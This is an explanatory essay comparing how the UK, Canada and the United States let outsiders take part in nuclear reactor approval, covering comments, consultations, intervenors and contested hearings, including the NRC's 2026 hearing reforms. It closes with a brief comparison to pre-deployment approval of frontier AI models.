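# Public participation in reactor approval in the UK, Canada and the United States, and what it offers for approving AI models

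## How a reactor is approved, and where outsiders can enter the decision

Public participation in reactor approval is the role that people other than the applicant and the regulator play in deciding whether a company may build and run a nuclear reactor. These outsiders may be neighbours of a proposed plant, Indigenous peoples, local governments, campaign groups, or engineers with no stake beyond a professional opinion. The United Kingdom, Canada and the United States all let them take part, but in very different ways. In the United Kingdom, an objector can write to the company that designed the reactor, and the regulators read the exchange. In Canada, an objector can address the commissioners who will make the decision. In the United States, an objector who meets some demanding legal tests can challenge the application before a panel of judges. How much an objector can achieve in any of the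 three countries depends on what the regulator is deciding at the time and what evidence it is using.

### What the regulator decides

A nuclear regulator decides whether a company has shown that it can build and operate a particular plant to the legal standards of safety, security and environmental protection. It does not decide whether the country needs nuclear power. If the company meets the standards, the regulator grants a licence or permit with conditions, then inspects the plant and enforces those conditions.

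In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates safety and security, while the Environment Agency in England and Natural Resources Wales in Wales regulate environmental protection. The three bodies described the main controls in May 2026, in ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*. A company needs a nuclear site licence from ONR before it installs or operates a reactor. To get one, it must show that it is competent to do the work and has a suitable site. The licence carries 36 conditions. ONR can also set hold points, which are legally binding stops at moments when the risk changes, such as the start of safety-related construction. Environmental permits are separate, and so is planning permission, which a government minister grants, according to the Environment Agency's *New nuclear power stations*. An outsider with an objection may not know whose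 decision it affects. The Environment Agency passes on consultation comments that concern someone else's decision.

Canada's regulator is the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC). "The Commission" can also mean only the members who sit at a hearing and make the decision. Like the applicant, CNSC staff appear before these members and file their documents at least 30 days before the hearing.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has commissioners at the top and a technical staff who review applications, as well as licensing boards of judges. It dates from 1975. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Because of this dual role, Congress made hearings compulsory in 1957, even where nobody objected, to bring some openness to the agency, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings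 for Reactor Licensing* (2026). Congress narrowed the requirement in 1962, but reactor construction permits still need a hearing.

### What the applicant submits

The applicant must show that the plant is safe. British regulators call the central document a safety case. It sets out the developer's claims, arguments and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company legally responsible for the plant (the "dutyholder") writes and owns the safety case, as the regulator, ONR, stressed in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026).

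ONR's 2014 assessment principles, which *Introduction to Safety Case Presentation* reproduces in part, call for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. Suppose the claim is that the reactor core stays cool if the plant loses its outside electricity supply. The argument might be that two independent systems can each cool it alone, and the evidence would be calculations, test results and maintenance records. A critic can challenge any part of this, for example by arguing that both systems draw on the same water intake or that the test did not much resemble the accident.

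A company that wants its reactor design assessed in Britain prepares an environment case as well as a safety case. The environment case covers radioactive waste, discharges and their effects on people and wildlife. The Environment Agency also asks for a high-level summary to help the public understand it. Lay readers will probably start with the summary, but weak arguments are hard to spot there.

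In the United States, the NRC also writes an environmental impact statement for major projects and publishes a draft, so that outsiders can respond to the agency's analysis as well as the company's.

### Approving a design and licensing a site

A reactor design is a product that its vendor hopes to build many times. Each plant is one copy of it at one site, with its own cooling water, flood risk, neighbours and operator. A regulator can assess the design and the plant together or separately.

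British regulators offer to assess a reactor's design first, through Generic Design Assessment (GDA), a voluntary review in up to three steps. The company that submits the design, called the requesting party, pays for the review. Before it begins, ministers must ask the regulators to assess the design because, according to the Environment Agency's *New nuclear power plants*, which designs deserve assessment is a question of national strategy, outside the regulators' responsibilities. Since there may be no real site yet, the company describes a generic one, which might be coastal, estuarine or inland, and the agency bases its conclusions on that description.

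The EPR, a design from EDF and Areva, went through this process between 2007 and 2012. EDF is now building it at Hinkley Point in Somerset and at Sizewell in Suffolk. The regulators assessed the generic design once, but a favourable GDA is not permission to build, and each plant needs its own licence, permits and planning consent. Regulators also leave some technical questions until that later stage, because the answers depend on the site, the operator's choices or equipment that hasn't been bought yet.

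Because of the split, much of the debate about a reactor's design can take place before any town knows it will get one, and the people with the strongest reason to read the documents may not realise they should. The Environment Agency tries to reduce this problem by publicising its consultations in areas where power stations might be built. Sometimes a site is chosen while the design is still being assessed. For example, Great British Energy-Nuclear, a state body, has picked the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor for Wylfa in Wales, subject to contract, while the regulators are still assessing the design in detail.

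The order is not fixed either. ONR acknowledges that some companies now apply for a British site licence without any GDA. ONR must then satisfy itself during licensing that the design is suitable, even if it is not fully detailed. It needs much more information before it allows safety-related construction to begin.

American law groups the decisions differently. A company can apply for a construction permit, a combined licence that covers both construction and operation, or an early site permit, which counts as a partial construction permit. The regulator can still approve the design first. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which was meant to speed up licensing, set a faster timetable for certain combined licences to build an already approved design on or beside an existing reactor site.

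### Comments, consultations and two kinds of hearing

A comment, the least formal kind of participation, is a remark or question about an application. Making one gives a person no formal status. In GDA, the public sends comments to the requesting party, the company whose design is being assessed. The company must set up a website, publish information about its design and reply to the comments. The regulators see the comments and replies, and may use them in their assessment.

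In a consultation, the Environment Agency publishes its preliminary findings on a design, sometimes with a draft of the approval it is considering, and invites views before it decides. In the assessment of the UK HPR1000, a reactor proposed by a Chinese and French partnership, the comments process was open from November 2017 to September 2021, while the consultation lasted twelve weeks, from 11 January to 4 April 2021. People who used the comments process could question the company about its design, but only those who answered the consultation could respond to the agency's provisional views and tell it where they thought it was wrong. The agency holds a consultation only if the agreed scope of the GDA is wide enough for it to consider a full approval.

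The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) says in *The Participant Funding Program* that it holds a public hearing for every major licensing decision. The Commission members who make the decision take written and oral statements from the applicant, the CNSC staff and the public, and can question all of them. The *Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission Rules of Procedure* (2000) require at least 60 days' public notice, but deliberately give the Commission wide discretion over who speaks, in what order, and whether participants may question one another. The rules repeatedly call for a "fair, informal and expeditious" determination.

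An adjudicatory hearing is closer to a trial. Parties contest defined issues, and judges rule on the basis of a record. In the United States these are the contested hearings, which are hard to enter. An outsider must show an interest that the proceeding may affect (standing) and submit at least one admissible contention, a specific and supported objection to the application. In a memorandum to its chairman, the NRC (2013) listed the easier routes: written comments, public meetings, and the "limited appearance", in which someone makes a statement to the hearing without becoming a party to it.

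In March, the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) proposed new rules that kept licensing boards, with their mix of legal and technical judges, as the default for contested licensing cases. The agency finalised its overhaul at the end of October. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that hearings under the new rule start as soon as practicable after a contention is admitted, whereas they previously generally waited for the staff to finish their technical review.

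In the United States, "hearing" can also mean the compulsory hearing that dates from 1957, which is a separate procedure. For years the NRC used it to check its own staff's work at the end of a review, without the public taking part. In 2026 the agency turned it into a public meeting near the proposed site, held about 30 days after the staff accept an application. The meeting is in substance a comment session, and nobody argues a case before a judge. According to Morgan Lewis, the staff and the applicant give presentations, and then members of the public can speak for up to five minutes each, within a total of three hours. That allows 36 people to speak if they all use their full time. Staff answer questions on the spot where they can, and written comments remain open for two more weeks.

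### What "intervenor" means in each country

Readers who move between Canadian and American documents will meet the word "intervenor" in both, and it does not mean the same thing.

In the United States an intervenor is an outsider whom the NRC or one of its boards has admitted as a party. That status affects who can challenge a licence in court, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission et al. v. Texas et al* (2025) showed. A company had applied for a licence to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. A Texas state agency submitted comments, including some on the draft environmental impact statement. Fasken Land and Minerals, a private company, asked to intervene, but the NRC refused, and a separate appeal against that refusal failed. The Court held, by six votes to three, that neither Texas nor Fasken could ask a federal court to review the licence because neither had been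 a party. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses* explains that the parties are the applicant and whoever successfully intervenes. The case concerned a storage site, but the statutes on which the Court relied also govern reactor licences, so even a state government cannot ask a federal court to review a reactor licence if it has only commented on the application.

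In Canada an intervenor is anyone whom the Commission permits to make a submission at a public hearing. Under Rule 19 of the CNSC's procedure, this can be a person who has an interest in the matter or one who has expertise or information that may be useful. In an ordinary licence application the applicant is the only party, and intervenors are a separate class of participant. The CNSC's page for the public describes intervenors more narrowly than the rule does, as people with a direct or local interest who also plan to bring new and relevant information. This might discourage a distant specialist whom the rule would allow to take part. The rule is the legal text, so it is the more reliable guide to who can intervene.

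Many intervenors in a Canadian hearing have therefore done roughly what an American commenter does, so a long list of intervenors is not a list of litigants. Unlike American commenters, though, they may have made their comments in front of the people who decide, who could question them.

### Four questions to ask of any procedure

Four questions help show how much an outsider can do: who may speak, what they may see, who must answer them, and who pays for their expertise. Whether a process is called a "consultation" or a "hearing" shows rather little.

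The requirements for taking part differ between processes. In the UK's GDA, anyone can send a comment to the reactor company. In Canada, participants need an interest in the matter or some useful knowledge, and in a contested hearing in the United States they need standing and a contention. Lower requirements let in more people, but the decision-maker is usually less obliged to consider what they say.

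Outsiders' access to information limits how usefully they can comment. The Environment Agency expects a requesting party to publish its submissions, except for sensitive nuclear information, which it must withhold, and commercially confidential material, which it should withhold. In Canada, the Commission can close part of a hearing or restrict access to documents only if the need for protection outweighs the public interest in an open hearing.

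The duty to answer the public varies between procedures. In the GDA comments process, the company must answer. In a consultation, the Environment Agency must consider the responses before it decides. An American board must resolve any contention it has admitted, so even an objector who loses gets a ruling. A procedure can let many people speak without requiring anyone to explain why their objections were rejected.

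Outsiders also need money, because reading a safety case properly takes a specialist, and specialists charge for their time. The applicant has specialists on staff, and the regulator can recover the cost of its own from the applicant. Canada has a fund that helps outsiders hire specialists. The CNSC says no other nuclear regulator in the world has such a programme, so British and American objectors must generally find the money themselves or rely on volunteers.

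Any proposal for pre-deployment approval of frontier AI models has to settle the same four questions: who may speak, what they may see, who must answer them and who pays for their expertise. Leaving the public out is one way of settling them. Pre-deployment approval means that a company may not release or operate a product until an authority has agreed, and frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI developer, like a reactor vendor, would hold most of the evidence and have reasons to keep part of it private. But some of the nuclear answers would fit AI poorly. A test of local interest helps to identify the people with most at stake in a reactor, but because a model has no site, the same test would admit either nearly everyone or nearly no one.

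## The case for adjudicatory hearings: the United States

An outsider who becomes a party to an American reactor case has rights that a commenter lacks. The company must hand over relevant documents, the outsider's experts can give evidence to judges, and the judges must rule on the objection in writing, with reasons. Defenders of contested hearings think an objection is properly tested only when all of this happens. A regulator can read and acknowledge a comment, then approve the reactor without establishing whether the commenter was right.

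### Why defenders want judges

By the time a regulator decides on a reactor, its staff and the company's engineers have usually spent many months exchanging questions and answers. They may share an assumption that neither still questions. An opponent with its own expert has a strong reason to question it, and the company's witnesses then have to defend it to people who can tell a good answer from a vague one.

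In a 1974 case about the River Bend plant in Louisiana, the appeal board that then sat above the licensing boards observed that intervenors had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues the licensing boards examined. This was the appeal board's impression of its own caseload, not a count, and intervenors at the time had broader rights to question witnesses than they have now. The courts have also protected the hearing. When the NRC tried to keep emergency-preparedness exercises out of its licensing hearings, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, sued. A federal appeals court held in 1984 that the agency could not exclude an issue material to its licensing decision.

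Even while proposing to shorten contested hearings in March 2026, the NRC called them "integral to the NRC's decision-making on the application".

### From notice to ruling

A case begins when the NRC accepts an application for review and announces in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, that people may ask for a hearing. If the application is for a new reactor whose design has not already been approved, they have 60 days to read the application, which may run to thousands of pages, find an expert and write a petition.

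The petition must establish standing by showing that the decision could cause the petitioner concrete harm that a ruling could prevent. Boards generally presume that anyone living within about 50 miles of a proposed reactor has standing, and an organisation can rely on the standing of a member. Most local objectors therefore pass this test with little trouble.

Contentions are harder. Section 2.309(f)(1) of the NRC's regulations sets six tests for ordinary licensing cases, and a contention must pass all of them. The petitioner must:

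1. state the specific issue of law or fact in dispute;
2. briefly explain the basis for raising it;
3. show that it falls within the scope of this proceeding;
4. show that it is material to a finding the NRC must make before it can grant the licence;
5. set out the facts or expert opinions that support it, with references to documents;
6. show a genuine dispute with the applicant, by pointing to the part of the application that is wrong or to required information that is missing.

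The contention "Nuclear power is too dangerous to build near Miami" would fail nearly all of these requirements. A careful argument that the NRC's safety standard is too weak would also fail, because a board decides whether the application meets the regulations and normally will not hear a challenge to the regulations. A petitioner might succeed by arguing that a particular calculation in the application uses the wrong flood height, citing the page, and attaching a hydrologist's statement explaining why the error matters.

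The sixth test covers two kinds of contention. A contention of omission alleges that the applicant left something out, while a contention of adequacy alleges that what the applicant included is wrong or insufficient. In its March proposal, the NRC wanted petitioners to specify which kind they were bringing and name the legal requirement behind it. The agency described this as refining the criteria without raising them.

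The applicant and the NRC staff can both oppose the petition, and the petitioner can reply. An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board then decides whether to admit the petitioner. A board normally consists of a lawyer and two technical experts. If the board denies the entire petition, the petitioner can appeal directly to the Commission. If it finds standing and admits at least one contention, the petitioner becomes a party and the case becomes contested.

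The parties must then disclose documents relevant to the admitted contentions, identify their expert witnesses, and keep disclosing new material as it turns up. Intervenors can see some of the documents only under a protective order. NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) was meant to fit the procedures to different kinds of case. For most kinds, it removed the depositions and written interrogatories used in ordinary lawsuits. It also left most of the questioning to the judges. Citizen groups challenged the rules in court and lost, partly because a board could still allow cross-examination when this was needed to establish the facts.

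The judges take most of the evidence in writing. Experts file testimony, the parties suggest questions, and the judges ask the ones they think useful. The applicant has to prove its case on safety, and the NRC staff have to defend their own environmental impact statement. Any party can ask the board to dismiss a contention before the hearing if no real factual dispute remains.

The board then issues an initial decision with its findings and reasons. The losing party can ask the Commission to review it and can then go to a federal appeals court. The board's decision takes effect immediately by default, so the agency can issue the reactor's licence while an appeal is pending.

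### The injection wells at Turkey Point

In 2010 Florida Power & Light was seeking a licence for two new reactors at Turkey Point, south of Miami. It planned to cool them with treated municipal wastewater and inject what was left deep underground, into a layer of rock called the Boulder Zone. The Upper Floridan Aquifer, a possible source of drinking water, lies above that layer. That August, two environmental organisations and two local residents asked for a hearing. One of their contentions was that the company's environmental report left out the concentrations of certain chemicals in the wastewater.

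The board admitted this contention in February 2011. The company then revised its report to include the figures the intervenors said were missing, so the board dismissed the contention as moot. The intervenors filed a new contention that challenged the company's conclusion, and the board admitted that too. Its final version listed four chemicals, ethylbenzene, heptachlor, tetrachloroethylene and toluene, and the intervenors argued that the environmental impact might not be "small" if the wastewater migrated upward into the aquifer.

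The hearing took place in May 2017, after the staff completed the final environmental impact statement. Experts for the intervenors, the company and the staff testified about the geology and the chemistry. In July the board ruled against the intervenors, finding that the wastewater was unlikely to reach the aquifer and that, even if it did, these chemicals would have little effect.

The intervenors lost, but they still gained a lot. The company released previously unpublished data, and three judges explained in detail why they thought the aquifer was safe. A commenter might have received the data or a paragraph of explanation, but had no right to a ruling. Getting an answer about four chemicals took almost seven years, although the NRC spent much of that time reviewing the application as a whole. A contention can also become narrow, and here the board did not decide whether the reactors as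 a whole were safe because nobody had raised that question.

### How often petitioners get a hearing, and how often they win

The best recent figures are NRC forecasts, reported in an investor newsletter, *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026). The agency expects 15 proceedings a year to draw hearing requests. It expects boards to grant requests in about 60% of these, and about a third to reach an evidentiary hearing. If both shares refer to all 15, roughly nine cases a year would have an admitted contention and five would reach testimony. The other admitted cases might settle, or end as the first Turkey Point contention did, with the company supplying what was missing.

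A board grants a request if it admits even one contention, so a petitioner who files ten and has nine rejected still counts as a success. This is one reason the 60 per cent figure may seem high for a procedure with such a forbidding reputation. The estimate covers renewals and amendments of existing licences as well as new reactors, and it does not measure how many intervenors win.

Some challenges succeed. New York State challenged the renewal of the Indian Point reactors' licences, arguing that the analysis of severe accidents used poorly supported figures for how much a clean-up would cost and how long it would take. The board ruled against the state, but in 2016 the Commission reversed that ruling and told the staff to do further analysis. Outright victories like this seem to be rare, and this one changed the analysis but did not stop the renewal.

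People without standing have had much less success. A board may admit them if they could contribute something useful, but the NRC could find only two cases since 2004 in which a board had done so. In one the petitioner turned out to have standing anyway, and in the other the Commission overturned the decision. In March the agency proposed abolishing this route. That would make little practical difference to objectors, but it would remove the only route meant for experts who live far away.

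### Why intervenors pay their own way

An intervenor needs a lawyer who knows the NRC's rules and at least one expert willing to write testimony. The federal government pays for neither, as a result of decisions made over about two decades.

In the mid-1970s the newly created NRC considered paying for outsiders to take part. In February 1976 the Comptroller General, who rules on how federal agencies may spend their money, advised that it could if it found their participation necessary to decide a matter properly. That November the NRC decided against a general funding programme. A few years later it offered intervenors free transcripts and help with copying. Congress had meanwhile barred the agency from using money from its 1980 funding act to pay intervenors' expenses, and the Comptroller General concluded that the ban covered even the transcripts. In 1992 Congress made the ban permanent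 for spending acts of this kind.

The usual defence of the ban is that the NRC already employs a large technical staff to protect the public, so taxpayers should not have to pay a second set of experts to challenge the first. People who want funding reply that contested hearings exist to check the staff's work, which the staff can't do for themselves. If hearings are useful because opponents find errors, as defenders of hearings say, the argument for funding is the better one, since opponents will find fewer errors if they can't afford experts such as hydrologists.

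### What critics say about litigating safety

*NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, criticizes the old system's contested hearings as formalistic, lengthy and costly even after several attempts at reform, and says that many of the problems are unrelated to any material safety or environmental question. Defenders can reply that materiality is already one of the six tests, so a board should not be hearing immaterial contentions. This answers only part of the complaint, because the tests themselves take time to apply, and the parties can spend months arguing over deadlines, standing and admissibility before anyone gets to the engineering.

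Another criticism is that the procedure rewards legal skill. The NRC says that representatives who are not lawyers have often misunderstood its procedures, made arguments that a board cannot consider and failed to state their claims clearly. In March it cited these problems to argue that only individuals should be free to represent themselves, and that any organisation should have to appear through a lawyer. The same evidence could also support making the procedure easier for non-lawyers. If good technical objections fail because volunteers draft them badly, the agency could help with the drafting or relax the formalities, and the Commission has allowed non-lawyers some latitude in the past. According to Gayed, the final rule keeps non-lawyers' ability to represent themselves. The March text already protected that right for individuals, so Gayed's wording leaves it unclear whether a small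 local group can still appear through a member who is not a lawyer.

Another limitation, which better drafting would not fix, is that judges examine only what somebody has contested. If a reactor's most serious flaw lies in a part of the application that no petitioner read, the hearing will miss it. Defenders of hearings generally accept this, since nobody proposes them as a substitute for the staff's review.

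### The new rule on contested hearings

Congress and the President both pressed the NRC to speed up its hearings. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC, for certain combined licences, to finish its safety and environmental reviews within 18 months of accepting an application, any hearings within two years, and the final decision within 25 months. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, of 23 May 2025, called for a final decision within 18 months on any new reactor and within a year on an application to keep an existing one running. It also directed the agency to streamline its public hearings. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that the 18-month limit is seven months shorter than the one Congress set. The NRC concluded that its hearing schedule would overrun the new limits in most cases, often by a wide margin.

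The rule it proposed on 3 March 2026 is now final. The NRC published it on 3 November, and it has applied since 3 December to cases whose hearing notice appears on or after that date. Gayed describes three tracks:

| Track | Typical cases | Time to request a hearing | Target for completing the case, counted from the hearing notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The most complex, such as a new reactor without an approved design | 60 days | 262 days |
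| Focused | Most licence renewals and amendments that a licensee asks for | 45 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | Some small increases in a reactor's power output | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

Boards have 30 to 35 days after the petitioner's reply to rule on a hearing request. They then have 135 days to decide the admitted contentions in a Standard case and 110 in a Focused one. Only "extraordinary circumstances" justify more time. In March the NRC said it had granted extensions too freely, for instance when parties in a later Turkey Point case cited the application's complexity. It said the term now meant events such as illness or severe weather.

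The agency dropped two of its more controversial proposals. One would have made petitioners present more of their evidence when they file their contentions. The other would have split standing and contentions into separate rounds. According to Gayed, the final rule doesn't change who has standing or raise the bar for contentions, and it adds 10 to 20 days to several of the decision deadlines in the March version. He thinks the agency is trying to help the rule survive a legal challenge, since petitioners will find it harder to argue that they have been shut out. That seems plausible. On its blog, *Up & Atom*, Morgan Lewis predicts that the parties will have to work harder early in the case, but that the case will be shorter and more predictable.

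A company that has spent years on its application can do hard work early on more easily than a group that first saw the application a month ago. A deadline is a less visible obstacle than the merits showing that the NRC abandoned, but it may hinder volunteers just as much.

The rule also reduces what intervenors receive. The staff no longer have to compile a hearing file of documents about the application for the parties. Internal text and voice messages are generally exempt from disclosure. The NRC justified lighter disclosure by noting that technology has already made much information available, and it does publish many documents online. But published documents tend to contain an organisation's final conclusions. A right to disclosure exists to obtain evidence such as an engineer's doubts, which are more likely to appear in a message to a colleague.

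Timing is the most difficult issue. A hearing now starts soon after a board admits a contention, unless the staff cannot yet take a position or a party intends to seek dismissal. Objectors may therefore have to argue their case before the staff analysis they most want to challenge has been published. If this rule had applied at Turkey Point, the board might have heard evidence about the injection wells years before the final environmental impact statement existed.

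The NRC anticipated this objection. It designed the March schedule to leave room for two complete hearings, one on the initial contentions and another on contentions that arise from new information later in the review. A late contention must rest on information that is new and materially different. After a set date it must also meet the stricter standard for reopening a closed record, which the agency intends only critical issues to meet. An early hearing also helps objectors, because a company can change a design more cheaply before the details are finished. Whether the second hearing makes up for the loss depends on how strictly boards apply the test for late contentions. No board has yet had time to decide a case under the new rule.

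### The hearing that takes place even if nobody objects

Contested hearings take place only if someone comes forward. New reactors also have a compulsory hearing, which until 2026 gave the commissioners a last check on their staff's work. The commissioners held the compulsory hearing for Turkey Point in December 2017, five months after the board ruled on the injection wells. They could question the staff and the company about any part of the review, including parts no intervenor had complained about.

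The NRC dismantled this check in two steps. The first was a rule that took effect on 15 May 2026. NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) traces the required environmental findings to 1971, when a federal appeals court ruled in *Calvert Cliffs* that the agency's predecessor could not leave environmental issues out of hearings that covered safety. The predecessor then issued regulations listing the environmental findings a presiding officer had to make, including an independent weighing of costs and benefits and a judgement on whether the staff's environmental review was adequate. In 2007 the NRC deleted a similar list, which included safety findings, from another part of its regulations. It now reasons that *Calvert Cliffs* required only equal treatment of safety and environmental issues, so regulations that no longer prescribe safety findings for the hearing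 need not prescribe environmental ones. It also reasons that the statute requires a hearing but does not specify what the hearing must decide.

The second step was a policy statement in June, which replaced the late check with the early public meeting near the site. According to Exchange Monitor (2026), the NRC's explanation was that public input is most informative at that stage. This is a fair point about comments, since someone who knows that a road floods every spring can help more in the first month of a review than in the last.

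Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA), a campaign group, objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) that the meeting now takes place before there is any safety or environmental review to examine. The meeting produces no findings, and a staff facilitator can run it without any commissioners present. "The sufficiency review is gone," the group writes. The group is right about this, and the NRC's explanation does not really answer the objection, because hearing from neighbours early and checking the staff's work late serve different purposes, and the agency could have done both. The NRC can fairly reply that its regulations still require the safety findings before it issues a licence, and that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, still reports on applications.

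The group also complains that the NRC took no public comment on the change. The agency treated its April rule as purely procedural, so American law did not require it to invite comments. It had used similar reasoning the previous November to rescind some other hearing rules, saying that those rules did not affect the substantive rights of outside parties (NRC 2025). It did invite comments on the contested-hearing rule, received 33 distinct submissions, and then dropped the early merits showing and the separate rounds.

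## The case for staged assessment with published findings: the UK

In the UK, the regulators' own specialists decide whether a reactor design is good enough, without judges, parties or contentions. They publish their conclusions in stages, while the company can still change the design. Anyone can question the company about the design, often years before a site application, without first having to prove standing or hire a lawyer, but objectors do not get a ruling.

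### Why British regulators start with the design

Generic Design Assessment (GDA) grew out of the government's 2006 Energy Review. Experience with new plants had suggested that a standard design with an early safety case would shorten the regulators' later work and reduce uncertainty for prospective builders, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024). The first reviews began in 2007.

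The main argument for staged assessment is that mistakes cost less to correct before construction. If an assessor finds that two safety systems share a vulnerable cable route, engineers can move the cables on a drawing. Once a contractor has poured the concrete, the same correction may mean breaking through a wall, and the owner has a strong reason to argue that the original route is safe enough. ONR therefore wants to raise problems with designers while the plant is still a proposal. Assessing the design in steps also lets investors learn of a serious fault before they commit most of their money.

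The steps also help outsiders, who can see what worried the regulators, read the company's documents about it, and check at the next step whether the company dealt with it. The Environment Agency's *Ensuring nuclear reactor designs meet high standards of environmental protection* (2024) names retired nuclear engineers and scientists among the people the agency listens to. If one of them lives hundreds of miles from any proposed reactor, an American licensing board would probably not admit them to a contested hearing, but in Britain they can write to the company.

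### How a design gets in

A company first applies to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Officials look at its finances and organisation, and at whether the design fits government policy. The company must also accept the duties that come with GDA, including openness with the public. If the department is satisfied, a minister writes to ask the regulators to begin.

Two designs have entered the assessment process this way in 2026. In June the regulators began assessing TerraPower's Natrium, a sodium-cooled fast reactor that stores energy in molten salt, according to World Nuclear News' *TerraPower's Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process* (2026). In September the department directed them to begin assessing X-energy's Xe-100, a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026).

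The regulators alone decide whether to take a design on and whether to continue, so a minister's letter does not settle how far a review will go. They must consider the scope "meaningful", which means that it covers enough of the plant to support a judgement. A company with a well-developed design can go through all three steps, while one with an immature concept might go through two. ONR would turn away a company that wanted an opinion on its control system alone, because ONR could not judge the system separately from the reactor.

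### Three steps, with a statement after each

Step 1, Initiation, takes about a year and involves no detailed assessment of the design. The regulators and the company agree what the review will cover and when documents will arrive, and the company looks for gaps between what it has and what British regulators expect. A foreign vendor may have a large safety case written for another regulator that doesn't show, as British law requires, that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Roughly, this means that the company has reduced the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. At the end of the step, the regulators publish a statement of the agreed scope and timetable.

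The Step 1 statement records whether the company is seeking a full approval. The Environment Agency consults the public on its findings only if the company is seeking one. The company and the regulators settle this before the comments process opens, so outsiders have no formal opportunity to ask for the fuller review.

Step 2, Fundamental Assessment, takes about another year. The regulators look for "showstoppers", faults that could rule the design out in Britain. They concentrate on the company's claims, arguments and methods, and check that it has a plan for producing the evidence. If the company claims that two independent systems can each cool the reactor core, an assessor would check whether its method of proving their independence is sound, though the test results can come later. The regulators then publish a statement listing their findings, any design changes that might be needed,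 and the subjects they will examine closely if the review continues.

In Step 3, Detailed Assessment, which takes about two years, ONR assesses the evidence. For a full approval it typically covers 22 topics, including structural integrity, human factors and severe accidents. Its specialists examine a sample in depth and do not check every calculation. This is a good reason to want outside readers, because someone who knows a particular kind of valve or weld may look closely at a document that no assessor picked.

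The regulators hold a readiness review before Steps 2 and 3, and can refuse to proceed until the company corrects deficiencies in its work.

A full review aims at two documents. ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation (DAC) for safety and security, and the environmental regulators issue a Statement of Design Acceptability (SoDA). A review can also end in other ways:

| Outcome | When the regulators give it | What is left to do |
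|---|---|---|
| Step 2 statement | The company stops or pauses after Step 2 | The whole detailed assessment |
| Step 3 statement | The detailed assessment had a reduced scope | Subjects outside the scope, and any concerns that remain |
| Interim DAC or interim SoDA | The regulators are largely satisfied, but significant problems remain and the company has a credible plan for them | The company must solve those problems |
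| DAC or SoDA | The regulators are satisfied with the generic design | Site-specific approvals and later details |
| Neither | The design has an unacceptable shortfall, or the company has no credible plan | The company may propose further work |

Four designs entered the first round in 2007, and their vendors withdrew two of them part-way. The other two, Westinghouse's AP1000 and the EPR from EDF and Areva, received interim SoDAs in December 2011. EDF and Areva completed the assessment a year later. Westinghouse paused for several years and completed it in March 2017.

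All four designs that have completed a full GDA gained approval. This might be because the regulators never refuse anyone, or because companies withdraw weak designs and fix the faults in the others over several years of questions from the regulators. Readers can't tell which from the approvals alone. They would need to know what the regulators objected to during the assessments and what the companies changed.

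### From a query to an Assessment Finding

The regulators raise questions and concerns at three levels of seriousness. A Regulatory Query asks for clarification or more information and does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong. A Regulatory Observation identifies a potential shortfall in the design or in the case for it. A Regulatory Issue identifies a serious shortfall that could prevent the regulators from issuing a DAC or SoDA. If the company ignores a query or answers it badly, the regulators can raise it to a higher level. For an Observation or an Issue, the company must produce a resolution plan setting out what it will do to resolve the shortfall and when.

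One Observation on the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor concerned the fuel route, which includes the spent fuel pool. The company had submitted some relevant information, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation wanted a fuller demonstration that the plant could cope with faults there, and said it expected a safety case for those operations. The regulator had found that the company had not yet shown fuel handling to be safe. Under the British system, this is enough to require more work, even though the regulator had not found fuel handling to be dangerous.

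A Regulatory Issue is different from a GDA Issue. The regulators raise a Regulatory Issue during the assessment. A GDA Issue is a significant problem that is still open when the planned assessment ends but that the regulators think the company can solve. The regulators attach it to an interim approval, and ONR will not consider letting anyone start safety-related construction until the company has resolved the issue.

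An Assessment Finding is less urgent. ONR uses it where the generic case is sufficient but more evidence will be needed once there is a site and an operator. For instance, an engineer can't settle how to keep seaweed out of a cooling-water intake until the operator has chosen a coastal site. The future operator must address each finding at the appropriate stage, and the Environment Agency may make some of them conditions of the site's permits.

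Regulators could misuse this category by treating an awkward design problem as a detail to settle later. The requirement that the generic case already be sufficient should prevent that. Because the findings are public, outsiders can check whether it does by asking why the company could not have settled each one during the review.

### What an approval binds

None of these outcomes is legally binding. In its May 2026 statement, ONR described GDA as a voluntary process through which the regulators give advice. A SoDA is legally only advice to the company, and ONR can refuse an operator a site licence even if its chosen design has a DAC.

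An approval still carries considerable weight. ONR says it will not reassess at the site stage the parts of the safety case it assessed during GDA, unless design changes affect them. A DAC is valid for ten years, although ONR would reconsider it if important new information emerged. Someone who first hears about a reactor when a developer chooses a nearby site may therefore find that ONR considers the main design questions answered. Objections to the design have the best chance of succeeding during GDA, but hardly anyone has a local reason to object at that stage.

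### Writing to the company

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Comments Process* (2023) sets out the rules for public comments. The company starts taking comments at the beginning of Step 2. Its website must include explanations for people without technical training, and the company should provide a telephone number for anyone who needs help. People can comment through the website, by post, or by writing to the regulators' Joint Programme Office, which administers GDA and can pass a comment to the company without the sender's contact details.

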